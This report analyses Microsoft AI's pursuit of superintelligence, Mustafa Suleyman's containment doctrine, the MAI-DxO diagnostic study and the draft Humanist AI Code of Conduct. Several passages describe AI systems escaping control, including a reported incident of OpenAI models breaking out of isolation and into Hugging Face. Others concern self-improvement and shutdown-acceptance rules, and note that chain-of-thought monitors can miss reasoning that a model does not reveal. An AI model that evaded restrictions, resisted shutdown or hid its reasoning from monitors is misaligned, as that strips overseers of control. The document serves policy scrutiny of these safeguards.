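# Microsoft's pursuit of superintelligence and its public doctrine of containment

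## Microsoft AI and the terms of the dispute

Microsoft AI is a Microsoft division that trains AI models. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, has given it the goal of building superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human performance. He also argues publicly that developers must be able to contain such a system (set and enforce limits on what it can do) before they trust it to behave well, and that nobody should build a system that people cannot control. This report calls that position the containment doctrine.

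The doctrine comes mainly from the Microsoft AI division, which the company funds. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template* (Arshad, 2026) puts Microsoft's spending on equipment in its last fiscal year at $115.9 billion. People who follow the company disagree about whether the doctrine is compatible with the spending.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about medicine. Models improve quickly, so one that was at the frontier two years ago probably is not now.

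Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, compare AGI to one capable person and superintelligence to something wiser than all of humanity combined. They also note that no superintelligent system existed at the time and that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. Both terms are used loosely, though. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* treats them as broad names for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and contracts define AGI in their own ways.

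Suleyman uses "superintelligence" in two senses. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports that he regards AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, which he described on a podcast as a system that can improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control. He called that outcome "the anti-goal". Microsoft AI says it wants *humanist superintelligence*, meaning very capable AI that stays subordinate to people, has limited autonomy and tends to work within one domain, such as medical diagnosis. A system could therefore count as superintelligent in this weaker sense while being useless at almost everything else. Readers who miss the difference will think Suleyman is warning against what he is building. His critics think the difference is smaller than he makes it sound.

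Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit human intentions and interests. Suleyman separates it from containment, which is about what a system can do, whatever its aims.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with limited human input between steps. Early in 2026, Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou tested one by having it order a McDonald's cheeseburger to his apartment, and the burger was there when he got home (Herrera, 2026, *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*). The stakes were low, but the same kind of software can also send emails, edit files and spend a company's money.

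### Suleyman, Inflection and the making of a division

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Before he joined Microsoft, he argued in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book written with the writer Michael Bhaskar, that AI and synthetic biology would spread fast and that containing them was the great problem of the age.

By the time the book appeared he was running Inflection AI, a start-up he had founded in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan, an AI researcher who became its chief scientist, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Microsoft invested in Inflection and supplied its cloud computing. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* lists Bill Gates and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the other backers. Inflection trained its own language models and built a chatbot, Pi, whose selling point was emotional intelligence.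 The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and that Inflection had failed to increase or sustain its user numbers.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The regulator's decision, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), gives the fullest public account of the terms. Microsoft took on almost all of Inflection's team. It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could keep using its technology and license it to others. It paid a further sum for Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It also enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the engineers for a transition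 period.

Microsoft did not buy Inflection. It told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it did not need another chatbot or trademark because it had already built Copilot, its own AI assistant. The CMA nonetheless treated the arrangement as a merger, reasoning that a team and its know-how are the core of any business that develops AI models. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because it found that Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

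The CMA blanked out the sums in its published decision, so the available figures come from the press. Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes, in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*, reported a total of about $650 million. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* split this into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver, and reported that Inflection had 70 staff before the deal. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) reported that some of Inflection's investors got back 1.5 times what they had put in. Each report relies on an unnamed person with knowledge of the deal, possibly the same person, so their agreement on the total may not be independent confirmation.

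Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, created Microsoft AI around the new arrivals. Nadella (2024) announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that the division would advance Copilot and Microsoft's other consumer AI products and research. The existing teams for Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser moved under Suleyman, along with a generative-AI group. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, kept responsibility for AI strategy and partnerships across the company. Rajesh Jha, who ran the group behind Office, kept the version of Copilot that Microsoft sells to workplaces. Nadella also wrote that Microsoft's AI work would continue to build on its partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft AI had some very good researchers when it began, but the frontier models came from elsewhere.

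### Microsoft's three roles in AI

Microsoft has a financial interest in other developers and runs their models in its data centres. It invested $13 billion in OpenAI and later began working with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) notes. Its cloud service, Azure, makes it a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that operate cloud data centres at the largest scale. The investment also brought influence. When the CMA examined the Inflection deal it counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's own activities, because it took the view that Microsoft's first investment in 2019 had given the company the ability to materially influence OpenAI's policy. (The CMA had a separate inquiry into the OpenAI partnership open at the time and had not reached a view on it.)

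Microsoft also sells AI products, mostly under the Copilot name. According to Herrera, only about 4.5% of the 450 million customers of Microsoft 365, its office software suite, paid for Copilot features in June 2026. The company has been adding agents, including Copilot Cowork. Microsoft charges for Cowork partly by how long it runs and which models it uses, so the company earns more when customers give the agent more work.

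Microsoft's newest role is as a developer of large models. It had already trained smaller language models and image and voice models, but its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the computing power it could use for any one model. A renegotiation in autumn 2025 lifted those limits.

These roles are separable, which matters to the dispute because a promise about what Microsoft AI will build covers only one of the three. If Suleyman decided that a new model was too dangerous to train, Microsoft would still host OpenAI's models and sell agents that run on them.

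### The superintelligence team

On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team (MAI stands for Microsoft AI), which he would lead, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Other core leaders and researchers from the division turned to the new work, and the team included people Microsoft had already hired away from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies had used "superintelligence" in names first, including Meta, which had rebranded its AI efforts as Meta Superintelligence Labs that June. Goldman and Kahn judged that the word was, for the time being, "better marketing than science".

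Suleyman (2025), in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, described a small group whose mission was to build the safest and most capable systems, which would keep people in control. He advertised for staff in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, on huge amounts of data), post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behavior), multimodal models, infrastructure and products. He did not list safety separately, but developers do much of their alignment work in post-training, so the list alone is weak evidence of how many people work on safety.

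Suleyman told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models. In the same interview he said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make themselves better, and that Microsoft was pursuing it and should. This is in tension with his podcast remarks, which included self-improvement in the "anti-goal". The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because the anti-goal also included systems that choose their own objectives and escape human control, and he told Axios that deciding when and how to let AI systems learn on their own was "a difficult one to manage". But he does have to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of a technique his own team uses.

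### Who runs what now

For its first two years Microsoft AI combined a consumer business with a research effort. Nadella split them on 17 March 2026. According to the memos he and Suleyman sent to staff that day, reproduced in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Andreou took charge of the Copilot experience for both consumers and businesses, reporting to Nadella. Suleyman kept the models and the superintelligence work.

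Suleyman wrote that he had been working on the plan for some time and that it would let him put all his energy into superintelligence and deliver world-class models over the next five years. GeekWire described the same change as a narrowing of his role, at a time when Copilot was well behind ChatGPT. Both accounts may be true, since he lost a struggling product but kept an effort that Nadella now called foundational to everything the company builds above it. Nadella had reversed his position, as he used to argue that AI models would become commodities, according to The Decoder. That same month, Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, joined as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*.

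Constantin (2026), in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, reports that Andreou's organisation had grown to 11,000 people by June. On 1 October 2026, Ryan Roslansky, who oversaw Office and Teams, announced that he would leave at the end of the year. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, reports that the heads of those two products now answer to Charles Lamanna, who runs the platform on which Copilot and its agents operate.

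| Area | After March 2024 | After the changes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft AI trains | Suleyman | Suleyman |
| Copilot for consumers | Suleyman | Andreou |
| Copilot for workplaces | Jha | Andreou (product); Lamanna and Perry Clarke (platform) |
| Office and Teams | Jha | Roslansky from March, Lamanna from October |
| Bing and Edge | Suleyman | The March memos name nobody |
| AI strategy across the company | Scott | The March memos announce no change |

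Suleyman still has some influence over the products. He sits on a Copilot leadership team with Andreou, Lamanna and Clarke, and Andreou has a "dotted line" to him, a secondary reporting line that normally carries less authority than the main one. But Suleyman, the executive who speaks most about containment, no longer runs the business that sells agents. He can set limits on the models his own team trains much more directly than on the products Andreou and Lamanna ship.

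### The critique and the reply

Critics argue that Microsoft preaches containment while racing to build more powerful AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’* observes that the company's AI chief calls safety and alignment "the only thing that matters" even as the company invests in making AI more capable and more widespread. On this view, a developer that believed its own warnings would slow down, but Microsoft builds data centres, sells agents and has founded a superintelligence team, so it is in the same race as its competitors even if it speaks more cautiously.

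Suleyman replies that speed and restraint are compatible. He told Axios that "We are accelerationists", and he wants progress as fast as possible but under constraints. He also accepts a stopping point. In an interview on 30 November 2026, relayed by The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he said that "if we can't align it we should not build it". Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman has called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety and disclose to third parties how capable their models are. Defenders of Microsoft's course add that if careful companies left the frontier, less careful ones would lead it.

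## What Microsoft means by containment

Suleyman was talking about containment before he worked for Microsoft. In 2023 he used the word to mean society's power over a whole technology, but by 2026 he had narrowed it to a developer's power over one system. The change matters to the dispute because a company could control its own system while society still lacked control over the technology.

### From a technology to a single system

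In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), an interview about *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman defined containment as a permanent ability to slow down or stop any technology, at any stage of its development or use. That is a job for governments and whole industries. The book's ten-part agenda for containment includes a very large technical safety research programme, audits of what AI models can do, and using choke points in the computer hardware supply to buy time. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems.

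Suleyman worried less at that time about AI with aims of its own, which he thought might become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years. This may explain why so much of the agenda is about the people who build and use the technology. He was also developing AI himself at Inflection, and in *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, the podcaster Wiblin asked whether the company was making the risks from AI worse. The complaint that Suleyman warns about AI while developing it therefore predates his job at Microsoft.

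The meaning had shifted by 6 November 2025, when Suleyman announced the superintelligence team. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. The system to be contained is now one designed to keep getting smarter, and developers would have to contain it forever because it could keep improving itself. Suleyman still assigns this work to everyone, including start-ups and governments, so the essay's position is between the book's and what came later.

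According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman was prepared to give up some capability to keep people in control, and he called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". One issue was that AI models calculate with columns of numbers that people cannot read, while people need to be able to control them in words they understand. Axios pointed out that Microsoft's approach could be costlier or less efficient than that of developers with fewer safeguards.

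In an interview with Bloomberg (2025) that December, Suleyman turned these ideas into conditions. He agreed that Microsoft would not release a superintelligent tool until it was confident of controlling it, and he called containment and alignment "red lines". He also said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could "run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), a news report on the interview, described this as a pledge to halt the work if it posed a threat to people. That is broader than what he said, because it would also cover a model that threatens people while remaining under control, such as one that helps a criminal write malicious software.

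He still supported the 2023 agenda. He told Bloomberg that he still wanted international bodies for AI like those for financial stability and the climate, and that the work should start now because such bodies take so long to build. He also said that AI did not need emergency regulation, since it had not yet caused catastrophic harm, and he approved of European talks about scaling back parts of the EU's AI law. But he no longer used the word "containment" for any of this.

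On 7 January 2026, Suleyman wrote on X that containment and alignment are not interchangeable and do not necessarily come together. By then he was using "containment" to mean only limits on an AI system, according to NDTV Profit's report of the post. He argued that containment has to come first, because "You can't steer something you can't control", and that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

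There is a good case for this order. Computer scientists often cannot explain why a large model behaves as it does, so a developer who relies on alignment alone may not learn that it has failed until the system does something harmful. Limits can still prevent the damage if alignment fails, but only while the system cannot get around them. TechRadar recounts how, in July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got past the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Suleyman is worried about systems much more capable than those models.

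He seems to accept the point. He told The National (2025) that a system which could improve itself, set its own goals and operate with complete autonomy looked impossible to control. For such a system, putting containment first means that nobody should build it. Yet in the Bloomberg interview the same month, he treated the same three capabilities as raising the level of risk and calling for caution, audits and more government involvement. So it is unclear whether the doctrine forbids these capabilities or asks developers to be careful with them, which matters a great deal for a team whose leader has said that it is pursuing self-improvement.

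In the interview of 30 November 2026, Suleyman said that developers should not build what they cannot align, and should "stop entirely" in that case. Taken literally, this makes alignment the test and drops the order he had insisted on in January, but the wording probably doesn't mean much. The News International reports that the question was about keeping AI aligned with human well-being, so he may have picked up the interviewer's word. The same article paraphrases him as saying that companies should stop developing models they cannot reliably control.

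The change of verb may matter more. In 2025 Suleyman promised not to *continue* developing a dangerous system, and in 2026 he said that developers should not *build* one. Developers mostly find out whether they can align a model by training and testing it, so a rule against building has to rely on a forecast rather than on the test results that could inform a decision to stop.

The narrower 2026 definition of containment is more useful to engineers, who cannot stop a technology but can cut off a model's access to the internet. It is also less demanding for Microsoft, because it concerns only whether a developer can limit its own model. The 2023 definition concerns whether society could still slow AI down if it needed to, which also covers Microsoft's data centres and the OpenAI models it hosts. Microsoft could have excellent control over every model it trains while making AI as a whole harder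 to slow down.

### Five commitments and how to tell if Microsoft breaks them

Suleyman's essay and interviews contain five commitments, though he does not set them out as a list of rules. An outsider could catch Microsoft breaking some of these much more easily than others.

| Commitment | Source | What would break it | Could an outsider see the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can control the system | Suleyman, November 2025 | A Microsoft AI system evades a limit or a shutdown | Sometimes, if it happens in public use |
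| 2. The system tends to work in one domain | Suleyman, November 2025 | Microsoft AI builds general-purpose systems as a rule | Yes, though "tends" leaves room for exceptions |
| 3. The system has limited autonomy | Suleyman, November 2025 | The system acts more freely than its limit allows | Only if Microsoft states the limit |
| 4. No release without control | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Microsoft releases a superintelligent system that it has not shown it can contain and align | The release, yes; the missing evidence, only if Microsoft has to publish its evidence |
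| 5. Stop if control fails | Bloomberg, December 2025; The News International, December 2026 | Microsoft AI keeps developing a system that it cannot control | Probably not, unless staff or auditors disclose it |

Microsoft would give up the most by keeping the promise to stop. That promise is also the hardest to check, because development happens inside the company and the people who judge whether a system might run away are the people building it. In the essay, Suleyman asks who should assess developers' certainty that they can keep control, but he does not name anyone.

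Suleyman told The National that developers must be able to "provably" contain a system, secure it and prevent anyone from hacking or leaking it, but it is unclear how strictly he means "provably." TechRadar notes that no proof like those in mathematics guarantees that a resourceful AI system will respect every restriction. If Suleyman means proof in that sense, Microsoft AI should already have stopped work on any system that might escape control, since nobody can supply such a proof. A commitment to provide good evidence would be more realistic, but somebody would have to say how much is enough.

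Suleyman told Bloomberg that developers should declare how close they are to systems that set their own goals, improve their own code or act autonomously. Regular declarations backed by test results would give outsiders something to compare with Microsoft's conduct and make it much easier to question a later decision to continue development.

Microsoft's dealings with one customer give some reason to want outside checks on the company in particular. In the same interview, the Bloomberg journalist Mishal Husain asked Suleyman how much confidence anyone could have in such controls after Microsoft had disabled some services used by Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the ministry might be using them for mass surveillance, and Microsoft had at first said it had no evidence of a breach of its terms. Suleyman praised the reporting and said the most Microsoft could do was audit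 its systems and remove customers who broke the rules. Failing to control a customer is different from losing control of a model, but this failure became public only because a newspaper reported it.

### Building what nobody knows how to control

Suleyman writes in the essay that no AI developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to the question of how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. He then announces a team to build it. Others with the same worry have concluded that it should not be built. Albergotti notes that in the previous month hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a complete ban on superintelligence.

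Part of Suleyman's answer is that until somebody solves the problem, developers need to understand the routes both towards and away from superintelligence. That would justify a research programme, but it does not justify building very much. Most of the weight falls on a different argument, which is that Microsoft AI intends to build another kind of system. It goes roughly like this:

1. The danger comes from systems that improve themselves without end, act autonomously and range over all of science and society.
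2. A system designed for one domain, with real restrictions on its autonomy, has much less of these properties.
3. Such a system is therefore easier to contain and align.
4. Systems of this kind can deliver almost all the benefits that people want from superintelligence.
5. Microsoft AI will build systems of this kind.

If all of this is true, the tension mostly goes away, because the unsolved problem applies to unlimited superintelligence and Microsoft AI can pursue the limited kind.

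The account of the danger is plausible but incomplete, because people can misuse a system that has no autonomy. Suleyman told Bloomberg that he wanted to use AI to develop new compounds for renewable energy. A model that is superhuman at designing compounds might be easy to switch off but still very dangerous if someone stole it. His remark to The National about hacking and leaks suggests that he knows this.

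The claim about narrow systems combines a limit on subject matter with a limit on autonomy, but a system can have one without the other. It could cover every subject and be unable to act without permission, or cover only electricity grids and run one unattended. The limit on autonomy seems more important for containment, but Suleyman describes it less precisely.

Suleyman says that narrower systems pose "less severe" challenges. This is probably true, but challenges less severe than a problem nobody can solve can still be severe. He is inconsistent about how much safety he expects. He says that humanist superintelligence is built to leave out uncontrollable risks altogether, but near the end of the essay he hopes that his approach can avoid *some* of the risks, which is a much easier claim to defend.

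His examples of the benefits do not fit the argument very well. The essay describes a medical system, an AI companion for everyone and advances in clean energy. The medical system has a clear domain, but the companion is supposed to help anybody learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which is close to a general-purpose assistant. The energy work is also broad, ranging from battery materials to supply chains to nuclear fusion. It is hard to see how Microsoft AI would get all these benefits from narrow systems.

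The last of the five premises, about what Microsoft AI intends to build, is the weakest. In the essay, Suleyman rejects the aim of beating all humans at all tasks. A month later he told Bloomberg that the revised OpenAI contract allowed Microsoft to work on techniques with "the potential to exceed human performance at all tasks". He was describing what the contract permits, and a developer can use a general technique to make a limited product. But earlier in the same interview he had defined the risky kind of superintelligence in almost the same words, and Microsoft AI has since trained general-purpose models.

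### MAI-DxO and the meaning of "narrow"

Suleyman's main evidence that narrow superintelligence is possible is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system for diagnosing patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-authored, describes how the system works and how it was tested.

The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into an exercise. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model with access to the full case file answers only what the diagnostician asks. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The researchers also estimated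 the cost of every test and consultation.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures for a language model, which plays five doctors in a structured debate. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions, another chooses the tests that would best distinguish them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the output for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the same case independently and another panel picks the best answer.

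One patient in the set was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, investigated antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. When run within MAI-DxO, o3 generated a question about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
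|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The gap between about 85% and about 20% is large, but the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, who in practice might refer cases like these to a specialist. The researchers told them not to use search engines or other outside sources. That was reasonable because the answers are online, but doctors at work can look things up and ask colleagues. Every patient in the set was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in a healthy person. They say the results do not establish that it works in a clinic.

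Suleyman's essay makes the result sound better than it was. He writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% was their average and the best of them reached 41%. He also writes that doctors need many more expensive tests, but the version of MAI-DxO that reached 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. The version that cost less than the doctors was right 79.9% of the time, which is still remarkable, but the essay combines the accuracy of the first version with the lower cost of the second.

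MAI-DxO is very narrow in use, since it can only ask questions, order tests and name a disease, but the model underneath is general. The researchers did not train that model any further, on medical data or anything else. On its own, o3 scored 78.6%, so MAI-DxO added at most about seven percentage points. The single-panel version's gain was too small to be statistically significant, although its cost saving was significant. MAI-DxO helped weaker models more, and it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several developers.

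Suleyman's co-authors, Nori and colleagues, attribute the performance to the general ability of the models, which combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This is awkward for Suleyman's argument, because he needs an example of superhuman skill without general ability. The DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go would be a better example, because it could only play Go. But nobody has shown that the same approach would work for a subject as large as medicine.

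Defenders of the doctrine could reply that MAI-DxO is what Suleyman means by containment, because it puts enforceable limits on what a system can do, whatever the model inside it is capable of. That is a good answer for a hospital, but it doesn't make the general model any safer, because anyone with access to o3 can use it without MAI-DxO. Whoever trains the model is still responsible for containing it. In 2025 that was OpenAI, and for any model that Microsoft AI trains, it is Microsoft.

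### Whose doctrine it is

Suleyman presents the doctrine as Microsoft's. When Bloomberg asked whether he meant to set the company apart with a humanist approach, he replied "That is our position" and talked about Microsoft's 50 years in business and its reputation for being careful. But the texts are his own, since he wrote the book before he joined Microsoft, signed the essay himself and put the January post on his personal account.

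In September 2026, Nadella said that any pursuit of superintelligence must "help humanity" and that advanced AI must stay under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). He also called for broader access to AI and for businesses to have more control over the models they use. Nadella and Suleyman therefore agree on human control, but Compton's summary does not include Suleyman's further claims that containment comes before alignment and that Microsoft would stop if it failed.

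Nadella's other two points suggest a different idea of control, in which a business wants its models to follow its instructions and protect its data. Albergotti argues that this demand and the safety concern are basically similar, because Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, and unpredictable models are hard to sell for important work. He thinks Suleyman's worry about safety is genuine, and he may well be right that commercial interests and safety overlap here.

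They overlap only up to a point. Customers' interest in reliability gives Microsoft a reason to make its models obedient, but not to abandon a profitable model that might become uncontrollable later. Broader access could also conflict with containment in the 2023 sense, which includes the power to slow a technology's spread. It need not conflict with the later sense, since Microsoft can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs in its own data centres.

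Based on these statements, human control is Microsoft's position, while the promise to stop depends on the word of the executive who runs its model-building. His promise is meaningful because he has authority over what Microsoft AI trains, but a written rule that also bound his successor would be stronger. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, commits its models to accepting human intervention and shutdown.

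## The written rules and who can enforce them

Microsoft has written rules for its AI in several documents, including the draft Code of Conduct, and some bind the company much more firmly than others. A principle states a value without specifying what anyone must do. A policy sets out what staff or models must do, but Microsoft can rewrite it or grant exceptions. A rule is enforceable against Microsoft only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court, can penalise it for a breach.

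Microsoft began with six principles, adopted in 2018, which its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists as fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These values are so broad that they rule out almost no models by themselves.

The Responsible AI Standard is an internal Microsoft policy. Microsoft's employee code, *Achieving our mission*, directs staff to follow the Standard when they develop and deploy AI. The company has since rebuilt the Standard to respond faster as AI improves, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A manager may discipline an employee who ignores it, but nobody outside the company can enforce it.

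In a set of voluntary public commitments, Microsoft (2023) also promised that before releasing any new and highly capable model it had trained itself, it would have outside experts red-team the model, or attack it to find its faults. This is much more concrete than a principle, but Microsoft promised to share only summaries of the results, and only with "key stakeholders", so the public might never learn whether it had kept the promise.

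Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which is easy to confuse with the new Code of Conduct for models, restricts what customers may do with the company's AI services. Microsoft can enforce it by cutting off a customer's access, but the code does not limit what Microsoft builds.

| Document | Type | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles (2018) | Principle | Microsoft | Nobody |
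| Responsible AI Standard | Policy | Microsoft's staff | Microsoft |
| Voluntary commitments (2023) | Public pledge | Microsoft | Mostly public opinion |
| Frontier Governance Framework (2025, revised 2026) | Policy | Microsoft, for the frontier models it trains | Microsoft, and regulators where a law applies |
| Humanist AI Code of Conduct (2026) | Draft policy | MAI models and the teams that train them, from 2027 | Microsoft AI |
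| AI Code of Conduct | Terms of use | Customers | Microsoft |

### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI published its 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code will become the primary governing document for MAI models, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft AI Releases Draft Code Of Conduct For MAI Models* (2026). It does not cover the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* reports that Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for urgency, but did not specifically mention the July attack on Hugging Face by models from its partner OpenAI.

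Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that a model should follow the Code first, then the policies of the operator (the business that runs the model in its product), and then the user's instructions. A bank could tell a model to discuss only banking, and a customer could ask it for short answers, but neither could switch off the rules that Microsoft AI calls Absolute Constraints and Human Control Requirements.

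The Absolute Constraints are about harm to other people. For example, MAI models must not help anyone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or carry out offensive cyberattacks, mass surveillance of civilians, large-scale manipulation or the sexual exploitation of children. The rules still leave the model some judgement, because it can help with authorised defensive security work, including writing and testing exploit code that an attacker could also use. Microsoft AI acknowledges that some organisations in national security, public safety and scientific research may need capabilities that ordinary settings do not provide. It would be useful to know who would approve those cases.

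The Human Control Requirements are closer to the containment doctrine. A model must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not start its own goals, give itself more access, get around restrictions, hide records of its actions from human auditors or keep working after its authorisation expires. It should use only the access a task needs. If it cannot finish a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

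That list includes two of the three features in Suleyman's "anti-goal", setting goals and escaping human control. Help Net Security lists no ban on the third, self-improvement, so a model could presumably help to build its successor as long as a person had authorised the work. That fits Suleyman's remark to Axios that Microsoft is pursuing self-improvement, but it means a major part of the risk depends on whoever gives the authorisation.

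InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI's models are not allowed to communicate in ways that go beyond simple human understanding, so that researchers or automated systems can monitor them. The rule applies to a model's messages to other agents and to its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This is sensible, because agents that developed a private shorthand would be very hard to supervise. However, a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation behind its answer, so a monitor that reads only the explanation could miss the real cause.

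The rule on consciousness is more contentious. According to Digital Trends, the draft states that MAI models "are not conscious" and should not imitate consciousness or claim feelings or rights. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its document for its Claude models that it is uncertain whether they could have any moral status. In a statement in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Microsoft itself concedes that the science is "far from settled" and argues that training models to imitate consciousness makes them harder to contain, control and align. That argument could justify the rule by itself, since people may hesitate to switch off something that pleads with them, but it doesn't show that the models are not conscious.

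The Code fits awkwardly with Microsoft's doctrine of containment because Microsoft AI intends to train models to follow it, and training a model to accept shutdown is alignment in Suleyman's terms. Containment would be a shutdown that works whether or not the model accepts it. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft AI will also use guardrails and monitoring, which are forms of containment. The rule about minimum access would count as containment too if engineers enforced it through a system's permissions. Most of what the press has reported of the Code, though, is about how a model should behave.

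Microsoft AI has not yet trained any model on the Code. It opened a six-week public consultation, which runs until 26 October 2026, and plans to publish its findings and a revised Code towards the end of the year. The revision will guide model development from 2027. As of early October, Microsoft had published neither. It had already consulted academics and business leaders and held focus groups with members of the public. ITPro reports that the public consultation asks where the language is "too loose to evaluate" and what changes when several AI agents are involved. Until the revision comes out, nobody can hold Microsoft to the exact wording, and a current MAI model that resisted an instruction to stop would not be breaking a rule it had been trained to follow.

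### Fifteen behaviours and how to score them

Microsoft AI is also building a set of tests called the Humanist AI Evaluations. InfoCom reports that the first version covers 15 basic behaviours, including transparency and support for people's autonomy. Each behaviour is too broad to score directly, so Microsoft AI breaks it into narrower traits that an evaluator can look for in an answer.

One scenario tests whether the model makes clear that it is artificial when a user wants an emotional bond. In another, a user asks the model to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for them, and it should decline. In a third, the user interrupts a file transfer. The model should stop, and it should not undo the completed part on its own initiative. This last requirement is well chosen, because undoing the transfer after an order to stop would also be acting without permission.

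Other tests check whether the model makes unsupported claims about causes or offers false reassurance, which are worthwhile checks but have little to do with superintelligence. The examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft AI produced with one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1. Conversations can show what a model says about being switched off, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do after six hours of work with access to a company's servers, where the Human Control Requirements matter most.

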